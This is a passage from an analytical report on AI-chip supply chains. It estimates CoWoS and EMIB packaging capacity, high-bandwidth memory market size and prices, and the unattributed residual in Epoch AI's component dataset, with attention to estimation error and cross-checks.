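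Packaging capacity outside TSMC is even harder to measure than TSMC's own. Morgan Stanley's mid-2026 forecast put ASE and SPIL at 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and Amkor at 20,000, whereas DIGITIMES reported in November that ASE and SPIL would overtake Amkor for the first time in 2027. For the whole industry, UBS expected 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, while Morgan Stanley's figures add up to 180,000 and TrendForce's to as much as 200,000.

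Some AI chips will not use CoWoS. Intel's alternative, EMIB, connects dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate, so it needs no full-size interposer. According to Morgan Stanley, one version, EMIB-M, is used mainly for Amazon's Trainium3 and Trainium4 and Intel's server CPUs. A newer version, EMIB-T, will mostly be used for Humufish, a chip that Google is developing with MediaTek. Applying the CoWoS formula to every Trainium or TPU would therefore assign CoWoS wafers to chips that don't use them.

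Adding EMIB capacity to CoWoS capacity requires a common unit. Morgan Stanley estimates that one EMIB-T substrate holds 16 chips the size of Humufish, about four times as many as a CoWoS wafer, so it counts each substrate as about four wafers. On that basis, it expects EMIB capacity equivalent to 5,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2026, 15,000 to 20,000 in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end AI accelerators for data centres in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them. Any estimate that treated TSMC's CoWoS capacity as the limit on world production would miss the other 3.7 million.

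## Estimating the total supply of high-bandwidth memory

None of the three main memory makers reports its HBM revenue every quarter, so Epoch AI estimates one supplier's HBM revenue and scales it up:

world HBM market = one supplier's HBM revenue ÷ its share of the HBM market

The shares come from a market-research firm's quarterly estimates, such as those in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*.

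### One quarter from SK Hynix's revenue

SK Hynix earned $10.46 billion from DRAM in the last quarter of 2024, according to I-Connect007's *Server DRAM and HBM Continue to Drive Growth*. DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, includes HBM. SK hynix (2025) said that HBM made up "over 40%" of its DRAM revenue that quarter. At exactly 40%, its HBM revenue would have been $4.18 billion. Dividing this figure by SK Hynix's share of the HBM market gives an estimate of worldwide HBM revenue.

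| SK Hynix's share | World HBM market, Q4 2024 |
|---|---|
| 50% | $8.4bn |
| 53% | $7.9bn |
| 56% | $7.5bn |
| 59% | $7.1bn |
| 70% | $6.0bn |

Epoch AI's total for the quarter is $7.5 billion, which implies a share of about 56%. An error of three points in that share changes the total by 5 to 6%. *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (Counterpoint Research, 2025) gives the 70% share in the last row, which is for the following quarter. That share would probably be wrong for late 2024, because Samsung concentrated its HBM shipments at the end of that year, when Chinese buyers were stockpiling. An analyst who used it would have underestimated the market by a fifth.

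The same error in market share changes the total more when the calculation starts from a smaller supplier. Micron's HBM revenue was nearly $2 billion in its fiscal quarter ending in August 2025. Dividing $2 billion by Micron's 21% share gives $9.5 billion, which is also Epoch AI's total for the third calendar quarter. The total would be $11.1 billion if Micron's true share was 18%, and $8.3 billion if it was 24%.

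SK Hynix's revenue leads to a similar estimate for that quarter. Counterpoint Research's *SK hynix Tops DRAM Market for Three Consecutive Quarters* (2025) put its DRAM revenue at $13.7 billion. If HBM still made up 40% of that revenue, SK Hynix's 56% share of the HBM market implies worldwide HBM revenue of $9.8 billion. The agreement is encouraging, but the 40% figure was three quarters old by then, and both calculations use Counterpoint's shares.

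Those shares are also estimates, because Counterpoint has to estimate every supplier's HBM sales, including Samsung's, to calculate them. Counterpoint Research's *Samsung SK Hynix Rally on Partnership With OpenAI for Stargate Project* gave SK Hynix 62% and Samsung 17% for the second quarter of 2025, while Counterpoint's current table gives them 64% and 15%. The change would lower a total based on SK Hynix's revenue by 3% and raise one based on Samsung's by 13%.

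### Annual totals as a check

Micron estimated the global HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI checks its quarterly estimates against these annual figures.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.5bn | $3.5bn | $4.9bn | $7.5bn | $18.4bn |
| 2025 | $6.5bn | $7.9bn | $9.5bn | $11.2bn | $35.1bn |

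The annual figures limit how far all the quarters can be wrong in the same direction, but they are a weak check on any single quarter. If the fourth quarter of 2024 had been $6.0 billion instead of $7.5 billion, the year's total would have been $16.9 billion, only 6% below Micron's figure. Errors that offset each other within a year would not show up in the annual total. Moving $1 billion from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the third would leave that total unchanged, but a designer that used $5 billion of HBM in the fourth quarter would then have 49% of that quarter's supply instead of 45%.

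Splitting the annual total evenly would be less accurate, because it would give $8.75 billion for every quarter of 2025, about a third too much for the first quarter and a fifth too little for the last.

### The market in 2026

At a Goldman Sachs webinar in October 2026, an expert from TrendForce predicted that HBM revenue would grow by more than 230% in 2027, to over $200 billion, according to 华尔街见闻. That implies revenue of about $60 billion in 2026, roughly 70% more than in 2025.

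Counterpoint Research's shares show Samsung gaining quickly.

| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |

Counterpoint Research expects Samsung to gain more market share as it ships HBM4, the generation after HBM3E. Shares are changing so fast that using even the previous quarter's figure can distort an estimate. For example, dividing SK Hynix's HBM revenue for the second quarter of 2026 by its first-quarter share would underestimate the market by 14%.

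Using an old figure for HBM's share of DRAM revenue would cause a much larger error. Prices of ordinary DRAM have soared, and TrendForce (2026) forecast in May that total DRAM revenue would quadruple in 2026 to $618.7 billion. If SK Hynix kept the 35% of DRAM revenue that it had in late 2025, and HBM were still 40% of the company's DRAM revenue, SK Hynix would earn about $87 billion from HBM in 2026. If that were 50% of the world HBM market, the market would be worth $173 billion, almost three times the $60 billion implied by TrendForce's forecast. To match the $60 billion figure, HBM would have to be only about 15% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue.

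### Dollars, gigabytes and wafers

Analysts can measure HBM supply in dollars, gigabytes or DRAM wafers, and HBM's share of the memory industry's output depends on the unit. The wafer and gigabyte shares below come from TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026), and the wafer shares are for the end of each year. The revenue shares are the HBM totals above divided by TrendForce's DRAM forecasts.

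| HBM as a share of all DRAM | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| Gigabytes | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| Revenue | 23% | 10% | 22% |

HBM's share of revenue more than halves in 2026 because ordinary DRAM becomes much more expensive. HBM's shares of wafers and gigabytes both rise, so an analyst looking only at revenue could wrongly conclude that memory makers had turned away from it. The 2027 revenue share is rough because the DRAM forecast is five months older than the HBM forecast.

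Revenue is also a misleading measure of growth within the HBM market, so the next table converts it into gigabytes. The conversion uses $15 per gigabyte for 2025, the central price in Epoch AI's B200 cost study, and TrendForce's average prices for the other two years.

| Year | HBM revenue | Average price per GB | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $35bn | $15.00 | 2.3bn GB |
| 2026 | $60bn | $13.36 | 4.5bn GB |
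| 2027 | $200bn | $29.60 | 6.8bn GB |

Revenue grows faster in 2027 than in 2026, but the quantity of memory grows more slowly. It rises by about 50% in 2027, at the bottom of the 50 to 60% growth forecast in TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026). TrendForce's price, revenue and quantity forecasts are therefore consistent with one another, though all three could be wrong.

Measuring supply in gigabytes avoids the price problem but combines all generations of HBM. A chip designed for HBM4 cannot use spare HBM3E, so the total can look sufficient while the generation a designer needs is scarce. The number of chips also depends on how much memory each one carries. In June 2026, TrendForce expected Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to have 384 GB, but by August Nvidia was considering stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve. If the type of die and the number of stacks stayed the same,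 that change would cut each chip's memory to 256 GB. A billion gigabytes would then supply 3.9 million chips instead of 2.6 million, before packaging losses.

Wafers are the most useful unit for studying how HBM competes with ordinary DRAM, because both use the same production lines. *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (Ke, 2026) says HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as DDR5, the current standard memory for PCs and servers. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's shares for 2026 imply a slightly lower ratio of about 2.9, perhaps because some of the other DRAM uses older processes that fit fewer bits on a wafer.

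Converting wafers into gigabytes requires yields that suppliers do not publish. A hypothetical wafer might hold 500 memory dies of 3 GB each, or 1,500 GB in total. If 80% of the dies work and each layer of a twelve-layer stack has a 98% chance of bonding correctly, 78% of the stacks work and the wafer provides about 940 GB. With a die yield of 70% and a 97% chance per layer, it provides only about 730 GB, partly because small differences in bonding yield compound across the twelve layers.

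The same problem affects forecasts of capacity. Sean reports that TrendForce expects Samsung and SK Hynix to expand the lines that prepare dies for stacking from 380,000 to 540,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, an increase of 42%. Output in gigabytes could grow by more or less than 42%, depending on yields and on how much memory each die holds.

### What HBM costs

TrendForce's forecast of a large increase in HBM prices became more specific during 2026. In June, it predicted that contract prices would "surge multiples higher" in 2027, without giving an amount. *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다* (박, 2026) reports that in September TrendForce forecast a 121% rise in the average price. At a roadshow in Seoul on 18 November, TrendForce forecast a 122% rise, from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, according to Sean.

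Memory makers often quote prices per gigabit, while chip specifications give memory in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. The two are easy to confuse, and 华尔街见闻 gives the 2027 forecast as $3.70 per gigabit in one paragraph and $3.70 per gigabyte in another. The per-gigabyte figure cannot be right, because it would mean HBM prices were falling by more than 70%. An analyst who used it would conclude that $200 billion buys 54 billion gigabytes instead of 6.8 billion.

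The next table gives prices in both units. The HBM2E and HBM3E ranges come from Epoch AI, and the rest are TrendForce's figures as Sean reports them.

| Type of HBM | Price per gigabit | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, late 2024 | $1.50–1.88 | $12–15 |
| HBM3E, 2025 | $1.75–2.13 | $14–17 |
| Average, 2026 | $1.67 | $13.36 |
| HBM4, 2026 | At least $2.05 | At least $16.40 |
| Average, 2027 | $3.70 | $29.60 |
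| HBM4, 2027 | $3.00–5.50 | $24–44 |
| HBM4E, early asking price | At least $5.00 | At least $40 |

New generations of HBM cost more. TrendForce's *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025) estimated that HBM3E launched at a premium of about 20% and expected a premium of over 30% for HBM4, which has bigger dies and a more complex design. The 2026 prices fit that forecast. If HBM4 makes up 31% of the gigabits shipped and costs $2.05 per gigabit, the rest must average about $1.50 to bring the overall average to $1.67, so HBM4 costs about 37% more than older HBM.

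The shift to HBM4 accounts for little of the price increase in 2027. TrendForce expects HBM4's share of shipments to rise from 31% to 51%. At 2026 prices, that would raise the average price from $1.67 to about $1.78, or 7%. Nearly all the rest of the 122% increase must come from suppliers charging more for the same generation of memory. An analyst extending the estimates into 2027 therefore needs new prices for HBM3E as well as for HBM4.

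Other price forecasts for 2027 vary widely. In August 2026, TrendForce (2026) relayed reports that analysts expected contract prices to rise by more than 50% and that UBS expected an average rise of about 79%. *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) cites memory industry sources who said prices could more than double, and Goldman Sachs expected the main suppliers' prices to rise by 100 to 160%. Increases of 50 to 160% from a 2026 average of $13.36 per gigabyte would give a 2027 average of $20 to $35.

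Even forecasts made a few months ahead have been wrong. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) forecast a slight rise in HBM3E prices in 2026. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis*, from the third quarter of 2026, describes a small fall in the average HBM price for the year, even though the more expensive HBM4 had begun shipping.

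The height of a stack also affects the price per gigabyte. Every stack needs a base die, so a stack with fewer memory dies spreads the base die's cost over fewer gigabytes. In September, TrendForce expected eight-layer stacks to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte than twelve-layer ones, according to 박. By late October, TrendForce's estimate for HBM4 was 5 to 10%.

### When one buyer pays a different price

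Even an accurate average price per gigabyte can misstate one buyer's spending, because buyers may pay different prices. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used $24.3 billion of HBM in 2025, or 69% of the market. If Nvidia paid 10% less per gigabyte than Epoch AI assumed, the figure would be $21.9 billion, or 62%. The amount of memory in Nvidia's chips would be the same, but Epoch AI would have underestimated other buyers' share of the market by seven percentage points.

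Nvidia's price may well have differed from other buyers' in 2026. TrendForce reports that Nvidia was the first to negotiate for that year, in May 2025, when buyers had more bargaining power, and that it got early HBM3E prices well below those of 2025. The market tightened in the third quarter, and suppliers gained enough leverage to renegotiate contracts they considered underpriced. An analyst who knew only the early contract price or only the later market price could have misjudged what Nvidia paid over the year.

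Contracts also delay price changes. TrendForce reports that the three suppliers set HBM prices annually, so contract prices did not follow the quarterly rises in ordinary DRAM prices. Money Today (2026) reports that Samsung is settling HBM prices and volumes for 2027 according to each customer's requirements. 华尔街见闻 reports that long-term agreements cover 60 to 70% of supply in the wider DRAM market, and that buyers can negotiate for additional volume at higher prices.

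A buyer can pay several prices for memory at once. If it buys 65% of its memory under an old agreement at $20 per gigabyte and the rest under its latest agreement at $40, its average price is $27. An analyst who applied the $40 price to all of its purchases would overstate its spending by almost half.

HBM4 makes the problem worse because buyers use different generations. 华尔街见闻 reports that TrendForce expects HBM4 to bring in almost 60% of HBM revenue in 2027. Combined with its 51% share of shipments, that implies about $35 per gigabyte for HBM4 and $24 for everything else. TrendForce also expects Nvidia to account for 42% of HBM demand and Google for 31%, according to Sean. If those are shares of gigabytes, a single average price would put their shares of spending at 42% and 31% too. But if Nvidia bought only HBM4 and Google bought only HBM3E, their shares of spending would be about 49%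 and 25%.

The price Nvidia negotiates for HBM4 could matter even more. In a $200 billion market, the same 42% of gigabytes would account for 34% of total revenue at $24 per gigabyte and 62% at $44, the two ends of TrendForce's range.

Using old prices with new market totals would also make much of the memory appear to have no buyer. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $15 per gigabyte, the 6.8 billion gigabytes implied for 2027 would cost about $100 billion. Half of a $200 billion market would then appear unassigned, even if the analyst had correctly counted the memory in every chip.

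## Unattributed supply and the size of the error

Subtracting what the tracked designers used from the total supply of a component leaves the residual:

residual = component supply − tracked designers' consumption

Epoch AI publishes the residual for each component in a row called "Other". The row combines purchases by designers outside the dataset, unused capacity, components that manufacturing partners hold in stock, and errors in the estimates.

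The makeup of the residual depends on the component. Most of the logic residual went into chips for phones, PCs and other products from companies such as Apple and Qualcomm. Idle capacity matters mainly for packaging, because the CoWoS total measures capacity while the other two are based on sales. Partners' stock matters most for memory. Google and Amazon used about 14% of the HBM sold in 2025, or roughly $95 million worth a week. If their partners' stock grew by four weeks' worth of memory over the year, that would add almost $0.4 billion to the residual.

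Untracked AI chips are hard to count. Epoch AI notes that Meta had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips by March 2026, though most were probably older models far weaker than an H100. Intel hoped to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 chips in 2025 but probably fell short, since it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory that year.

The table shows the residual for several periods. Its last column gives how far the supply estimate would have to fall, in percent, for the residual to be zero.

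| Component and period | Supply | Used by the four designers | Residual | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, 2025 | 3.8m wafers | 0.4m | 3.4m | 90% |
| CoWoS, 2025 | 645,000 wafers | 561,000 | 84,000 | 13% |
| CoWoS, Q1 2025 | 125,000 wafers | 123,750 | 1,250 | 1% |
| HBM, 2024 | $18.4bn | $12.1bn | $6.3bn | 34% |
| HBM, 2025 | $35.1bn | $31.5bn | $3.6bn | 10% |
| HBM, Q4 2024 | $7.5bn | $4.85bn | $2.65bn | 36% |
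| HBM, Q1 2025 | $6.5bn | $5.56bn | $0.94bn | 15% |
| HBM, Q4 2025 | $11.2bn | $10.86bn | $0.34bn | 3% |

The logic residual is too large for any plausible error to eliminate, but it provides little information about AI chips. An untracked designer that used 100,000 logic wafers in 2025 would account for only 3% of the residual, which is less than the percentage uncertainty in the price of a wafer.

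### Subtracting one large estimate from another

In the last quarter of 2025, the four designers used an estimated 97% of an HBM market worth $11.2 billion, which leaves about $0.3 billion unattributed. If the market was really 5% smaller, at $10.64 billion, the designers' estimated use would exceed the memory makers' sales by $0.2 billion. An error of about that size is easy to make, because a market total calculated from Micron's revenue falls by 4.5% if Micron's market share was 22% instead of 21%.

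The next table shows the residual for that quarter if supply, consumption or both differ from the estimates by 5%.

| | Consumption 5% lower | Consumption as estimated | Consumption 5% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply 5% lower | $0.32bn | −$0.22bn | −$0.77bn |
| Supply as estimated | $0.88bn | $0.34bn | −$0.21bn |
| Supply 5% higher | $1.44bn | $0.90bn | $0.35bn |

The residual hardly changes if both estimates are wrong by the same percentage in the same direction, and changes most if they are wrong in opposite directions. In general, its standard error σ_R is given by:

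σ_R² = σ_S² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Sσ_C

Here σ_S and σ_C are the standard errors of supply and consumption, and ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If each standard error is 5% and the errors are uncorrelated, σ_R is $0.78 billion, more than twice the residual. The correlation is probably low for HBM, because the supply estimate comes from memory makers' revenue and the consumption estimate mostly from chip designers' revenue.

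Timing alone could also double the residual. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert Nvidia's inventory, its unfinished chips held about $2.6 billion of memory. Epoch AI assigns all of that memory to the last quarter of 2025. Moving an eighth of it into January 2026 would add more than $0.3 billion to the residual.

### How the simulation produces an interval

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval for each estimate, based on 10,000 simulation draws. For each draw, the model calculates the share of each component's supply that the designers used. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

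In an earlier version of the model, Epoch AI used triangular distributions, in which the probability rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. Because the model drew each input independently, few draws combined several extreme values in the same direction. For example, the product of four inputs, each uncertain by 10%, is uncertain by about 20% if their errors are independent, but it is off by about 40% if all four are wrong by 10% in the same direction.

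Some inputs tend to be wrong together. Epoch AI based its price range for the B300 on its range for the B200, so if the B200 price is too high, the B300 price probably is too. If an analyst sampled the two prices independently, a high price for one would often offset a low price for the other, and the interval for the total number of Blackwell chips would be too narrow.

The interval also depends on the model's structure being right. For Trainium2, Epoch AI originally had to guess what share of Amazon's chips were at two data centre sites. A simulation based on that evidence gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon later disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which is just inside the interval but far below Epoch AI's first published estimate of 2.5 million.

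Epoch AI corrected the Trainium2 count in March 2026, before it launched the component dataset. Without that correction, the error would have changed the HBM residual substantially. Trainium2 has about as much memory as an H100, so 1.1 million nonexistent chips would have added about $1.3 billion to the designers' estimated memory use. An interval would not have allowed for the bug in Epoch AI's Nvidia price code either, because analysts do not assign a range to mistakes they don't know about.

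Agreement between sources that rely on one another can also make an analyst too confident. Epoch AI takes its figures for CoWoS capacity largely from the industry site SemiWiki, then cites SemiWiki's estimates of AMD's and Google's shares of CoWoS as support for its own. If SemiWiki's capacity figures are wrong, both sets of shares could be wrong in the same way. Likewise, a persistent error in Counterpoint's market-share estimates would affect the HBM totals for several quarters.

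### When demand exceeds supply

In some draws, the four designers' estimated use of a component exceeds its estimated supply. They can't use more than exists, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Epoch AI then shows the residual as zero, because its charts must add up to 100% of supply. It warns that a zero does not necessarily mean the designers used everything, since errors or timing assumptions may have pushed estimated demand above supply.

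Replacing negative residuals with zero hides how far apart the two estimates are and can inflate totals. Suppose supply is $10 billion in each of two quarters and designers use $9.8 billion in each, so the true residual is $0.4 billion over the two quarters. If the analyst assigns $0.5 billion of the first quarter's use to the second, the residuals become $0.7 billion and −$0.3 billion. They still add up to $0.4 billion, but replacing the second with zero raises the total to $0.7 billion.

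Averaging simulation draws can have the same effect. With a central residual of $0.34 billion and a standard error of $0.78 billion, about a third of draws would be negative if the errors were normally distributed. Setting those draws to zero would raise the average to about $0.51 billion. The median would not change, which is a good reason to report medians.

Epoch AI calls the first quarter of 2025 fragile for CoWoS because demand exceeds supply in many draws. The four designers used an estimated 99% of capacity, leaving a residual of about 1,250 wafers. But the trade reports behind the capacity estimate support a range of 116,000 to 133,000 wafers, so the residual is far too small to show whether TSMC had spare capacity.

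### Chinese stockpiling in late 2024

HBM in the last quarter of 2024 is the best case for treating a residual as evidence of real purchases. Epoch AI could not assign about 36% of that quarter's supply, or $2.65 billion, to the four designers. The Epoch AI FAQ gives 38%, which would be about $2.85 billion.

Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM at the time. SemiAnalysis's figure of 7 million stacks from Samsung comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. It covers the weeks between 2 December 2024, when the US government announced export controls, and 31 December, when it required full compliance. Epoch AI assumes that most were 16 GB stacks of HBM2E, an older generation, because Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 GB of it in four stacks. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the value is:

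7 million × 16 GB × $12 to $15 = $1.3 to $1.7 billion

The December shipments would therefore explain 51 to 63% of the residual, leaving $1.0 to $1.3 billion unexplained. If the stacks held 24 GB each, the shipments would be worth $2.0 to $2.5 billion at the same prices, which is most of the residual.

Other shipments to China could explain more of the residual. Patel and colleagues estimate that China received 11.4 million HBM stacks directly from Samsung and 13 million from all suppliers and channels. In a later report on Huawei, Epoch AI says that China stockpiled all 13 million in the last few months of 2024. At 16 GB each, they would be worth $2.5 to $3.1 billion, about as much as the entire residual. But some probably arrived earlier. Taipei Times (2024) reported in August that Chinese companies had been buying more HBM since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30% of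 Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half. Epoch AI's figure also matches the one in the SemiAnalysis article, so it is not independent support for the stockpiling estimate.

Samsung's revenue suggests that 7 million stacks is a high estimate for one month, though not impossible. SK Hynix earned at least $4.2 billion of the quarter's $7.5 billion, leaving at most $3.3 billion for Samsung and Micron. The December shipments to China would have been 41 to 51% of that. The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* reports that analysts put China's share of Samsung's HBM sales at only about 20%, although that figure may describe a longer period. 황's *삼성전자 4분기 반도체 영업익 2.9조…1분기 실적 개선 제한적* reports that Samsung's HBM revenue rose 1.9-fold in the fourth quarter. If that rise is relative to the previous quarter, it was at most about $1.6 billion, and shipments to China would have had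 to account for most or all of it unless Samsung diverted memory from other customers.

The four designers used 64 to 68% of HBM throughout 2024, so the residual was about a third of supply all year. Epoch AI says the residual increased sharply from the third quarter to the fourth. It did rise in dollars, from $1.6–1.8 billion to $2.65 billion, but most of that increase came from growth in the whole market. The large fourth-quarter residual is therefore weak evidence of a December rush, although Chinese companies' earlier purchases may help explain why the residual was large all year.

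The residual's fall in the next quarter is better evidence. It dropped by $1.7 billion, to $0.94 billion, just after the controls took effect. The drop is close to the estimated value of the December shipments, and Samsung warned that the restrictions would hurt its HBM sales.

But Samsung gave a second reason to expect weak sales. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E* (2025) reports that Samsung expected a temporary gap in demand as major customers switched their orders to its improved HBM3E. If those customers used memory they already had while they waited, Samsung's sales would fall even though the customers' consumption did not, and the residual would shrink even if Chinese demand stayed the same.

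Nvidia's own memory inventory could also explain part of the late-2024 residual. Nvidia already held roughly $1.3 billion of memory in January 2025, and the lag rule assigns all of it to 2025. Any of that memory Nvidia added to its inventory in the last quarter of 2024 would therefore appear in that quarter's residual. Stockpiling in China is a good explanation for much of the $2.65 billion, but the residual cannot measure how much China bought.

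### Why annual figures are more reliable

Timing errors within a year cancel out in the annual residual, leaving only those that move components into a different year. The annual HBM supply estimate is also better supported, because it is close to the totals from Micron and Goldman Sachs.

Epoch AI puts the probability that the four designers' estimated use exceeded supply in 2025 at about 0% for CoWoS and 5% for HBM. The annual residuals are therefore likely to be real, but the size of the HBM residual is very uncertain. If the errors are roughly symmetrical, a 5% chance of falling below zero implies a 90% interval from about zero to $7.2 billion, around a central estimate of $3.6 billion.

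These probabilities cover only the uncertainty in the model's inputs, and at least one known discrepancy suggests that the HBM residual is too large. Epoch AI's count of Blackwells sold through October 2025 is 460,000 below Nvidia's disclosed total. Even if all the missing chips were B200s, which have less memory than B300s, they would contain about $1.3 billion of HBM. Counting all of it in 2025 would cut the residual to $2.3 billion. With the same spread of errors, the probability that demand exceeds supply would rise from 5% to about 15%.

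Epoch AI estimates that the HBM residual fell from 34% of supply in 2024 to 10% in 2025. The fall is more reliable than either year's exact figure. The top of the 2025 interval, $7.2 billion, is about 21% of that year's supply. Even if the 2025 residual were that large, the share would still have fallen unless Epoch AI had also overestimated the 2024 residual by a wide margin.

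## Checking component estimates against chip counts

Epoch AI says the annual figures in its component dataset deserve a fair amount of confidence because they are similar to several independent estimates. This similarity supports the figures only if the estimates measure the same thing, cover the same period and rest on separate evidence.

### When agreement is evidence

Each estimate equals the true value plus an error. Subtracting one estimate from the other removes the true value and leaves the difference between the two errors. Any error that both estimates share also cancels, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

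The table shows how far apart the two estimates would typically be, and how accurate their average would be, for different correlations between their errors. The calculations use a standard error of 15% for each estimate.

| Correlation between the errors | Typical gap between the estimates | Standard error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 15% |

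Estimates that share most of their errors agree more closely than independent ones, but averaging them adds almost no accuracy. A very close match can therefore be a reason to check whether the estimates share a source.

Numbers can also match when they measure different things. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley forecast of 688,000 wafers for all AI processors that year. In May 2026, Chan and colleagues at the same bank estimated 2025 demand for CoWoS wafers at 690,000. The two totals differ by 0.3%, but the earlier one may refer to logic wafers. The forecast's stated value of $14.57 billion is about $21,200 per wafer, well above the $12,000 to $17,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a CoWoS wafer. The figures for individual companies also differ widely. For Nvidia, the forecast gives 535,000 wafers and the later note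 gives 425,000.

A small difference in dates matters when production is growing quickly. If Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging capacity stayed constant, moving a twelve-month window from January–December 2025 to February 2025–January 2026 would add about 19,000 CoWoS wafers, or 5%, to Nvidia's total.

### Comparisons that test nothing

Because Epoch AI calculates components from its own chip counts, converting them back into chips returns the original count, right or wrong.

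Comparing Epoch AI's two component studies does not test the chip counts either, because both take their chip volumes from AI Chip Sales. The earlier study found that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS and HBM supply in 2025, and the current dataset gives about 87% for CoWoS and 90% for HBM. The similarity is evidence only about the conversion and supply assumptions.

Google's TPUs involve a further overlap, because Epoch AI derives their price from production cost and Broadcom's gross margin. The number of TPUs is then:

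units = revenue ÷ price = revenue × (1 − margin) ÷ unit cost

Here revenue is what Google pays Broadcom for TPUs. To find what the components cost in total, an analyst multiplies the units by the unit cost:

component spending = units × unit cost = revenue × (1 − margin)

If both datasets use the same unit cost, it cancels out, and Google's estimated component spending depends only on Broadcom's revenue and margin. Shifting components between quarters changes when the spending occurs but does not reintroduce the unit cost.

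The production cost assumed for each chip still affects estimates of physical quantities. For example, suppose Google spent $12 billion entirely on TPU v7s and Broadcom's margin was 60%. The table uses Epoch AI's range for the v7's production cost and, following Chan and colleagues' note, assumes 192 GB of memory per chip and 16 chips per CoWoS wafer. It ignores packaging losses.

| Assumed unit cost | TPUs | Component spending | CoWoS wafers | Memory |
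|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,600 | 1.04 million | $4.8bn | 65,000 | 200 million GB |
| $5,000 | 960,000 | $4.8bn | 60,000 | 184 million GB |
| $5,500 | 873,000 | $4.8bn | 55,000 | 168 million GB |

A 50% margin would raise spending to $6.0 billion in every row, and a 65% margin would lower it to $4.2 billion. An outside estimate of Google's total component spending could therefore test the revenue and margin, but only an estimate of wafers, gigabytes or chips could test the unit cost.

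A change in an assumed price does not fully cancel out of the estimated spending on a single component. If memory makes up half of the unit cost and an analyst raises its assumed price by 20%, the unit cost rises by 10%. The estimated number of TPUs and the gigabytes they contain then fall by 9%, while the estimated spending on memory rises by 9%. The new estimate could therefore be higher than another estimate in dollars but lower in gigabytes.

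Production cost cancels out for Nvidia's finished goods, as it does for TPUs. Epoch AI divides the goods' dollar value by a production cost to estimate the number of chips, so multiplying that number by the same cost returns the value on the balance sheet. The cost does not cancel out for Nvidia's sales, because Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from a selling price. Component costs still affect that estimate, though less strongly, because Epoch AI bases part of the B300's price premium on its extra memory. At $15 per gigabyte, 96 GB costs $1,440, which adds about $5,800 to the price at a 75% margin. Assuming a higher memory cost therefore raises the B300's estimated price and lowers the estimated number sold.

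### Checks that can fail

Outside estimates of component supply provide a real test of chip counts, because designers cannot use more components than exist. However, the test is loose. Epoch AI's chip counts for 2025 could all have been 15% higher before the four designers' use of CoWoS exceeded its estimated supply, 11% higher before their use of HBM did, and more than nine times as high before their use of logic did.

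The test is even weaker for a single small designer. Subtracting Nvidia, AMD and Google from the four-designer total leaves about 48,000 CoWoS wafers for Amazon in 2025. Another 84,000 wafers are unassigned, so Amazon's count could have been 2.75 times as high without exceeding supply. Because the test only sets an upper limit, it also cannot detect an undercount, such as the gap of about 15% between Epoch AI's Blackwell count and Nvidia's own figure.

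Estimates for individual designers can reveal both overestimates and underestimates. The table compares estimates of CoWoS wafers from Epoch AI, JP Morgan (as reported by Epoch AI), and Chan and colleagues. The Epoch AI figure for Amazon is the 48,000 wafers calculated above.

| Designer and year | Epoch AI | JP Morgan | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 | 200,000 |
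| Nvidia, 2025 | 377,000 | – | 425,000 |
| AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 | 40,000 |
| AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 | 60,000 |
| Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (all Broadcom) | 68,000 (all Broadcom) |
| Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (all Broadcom) | 85,000 (all Broadcom) |
| Amazon, 2025 | 48,000 | – | 65,000 |

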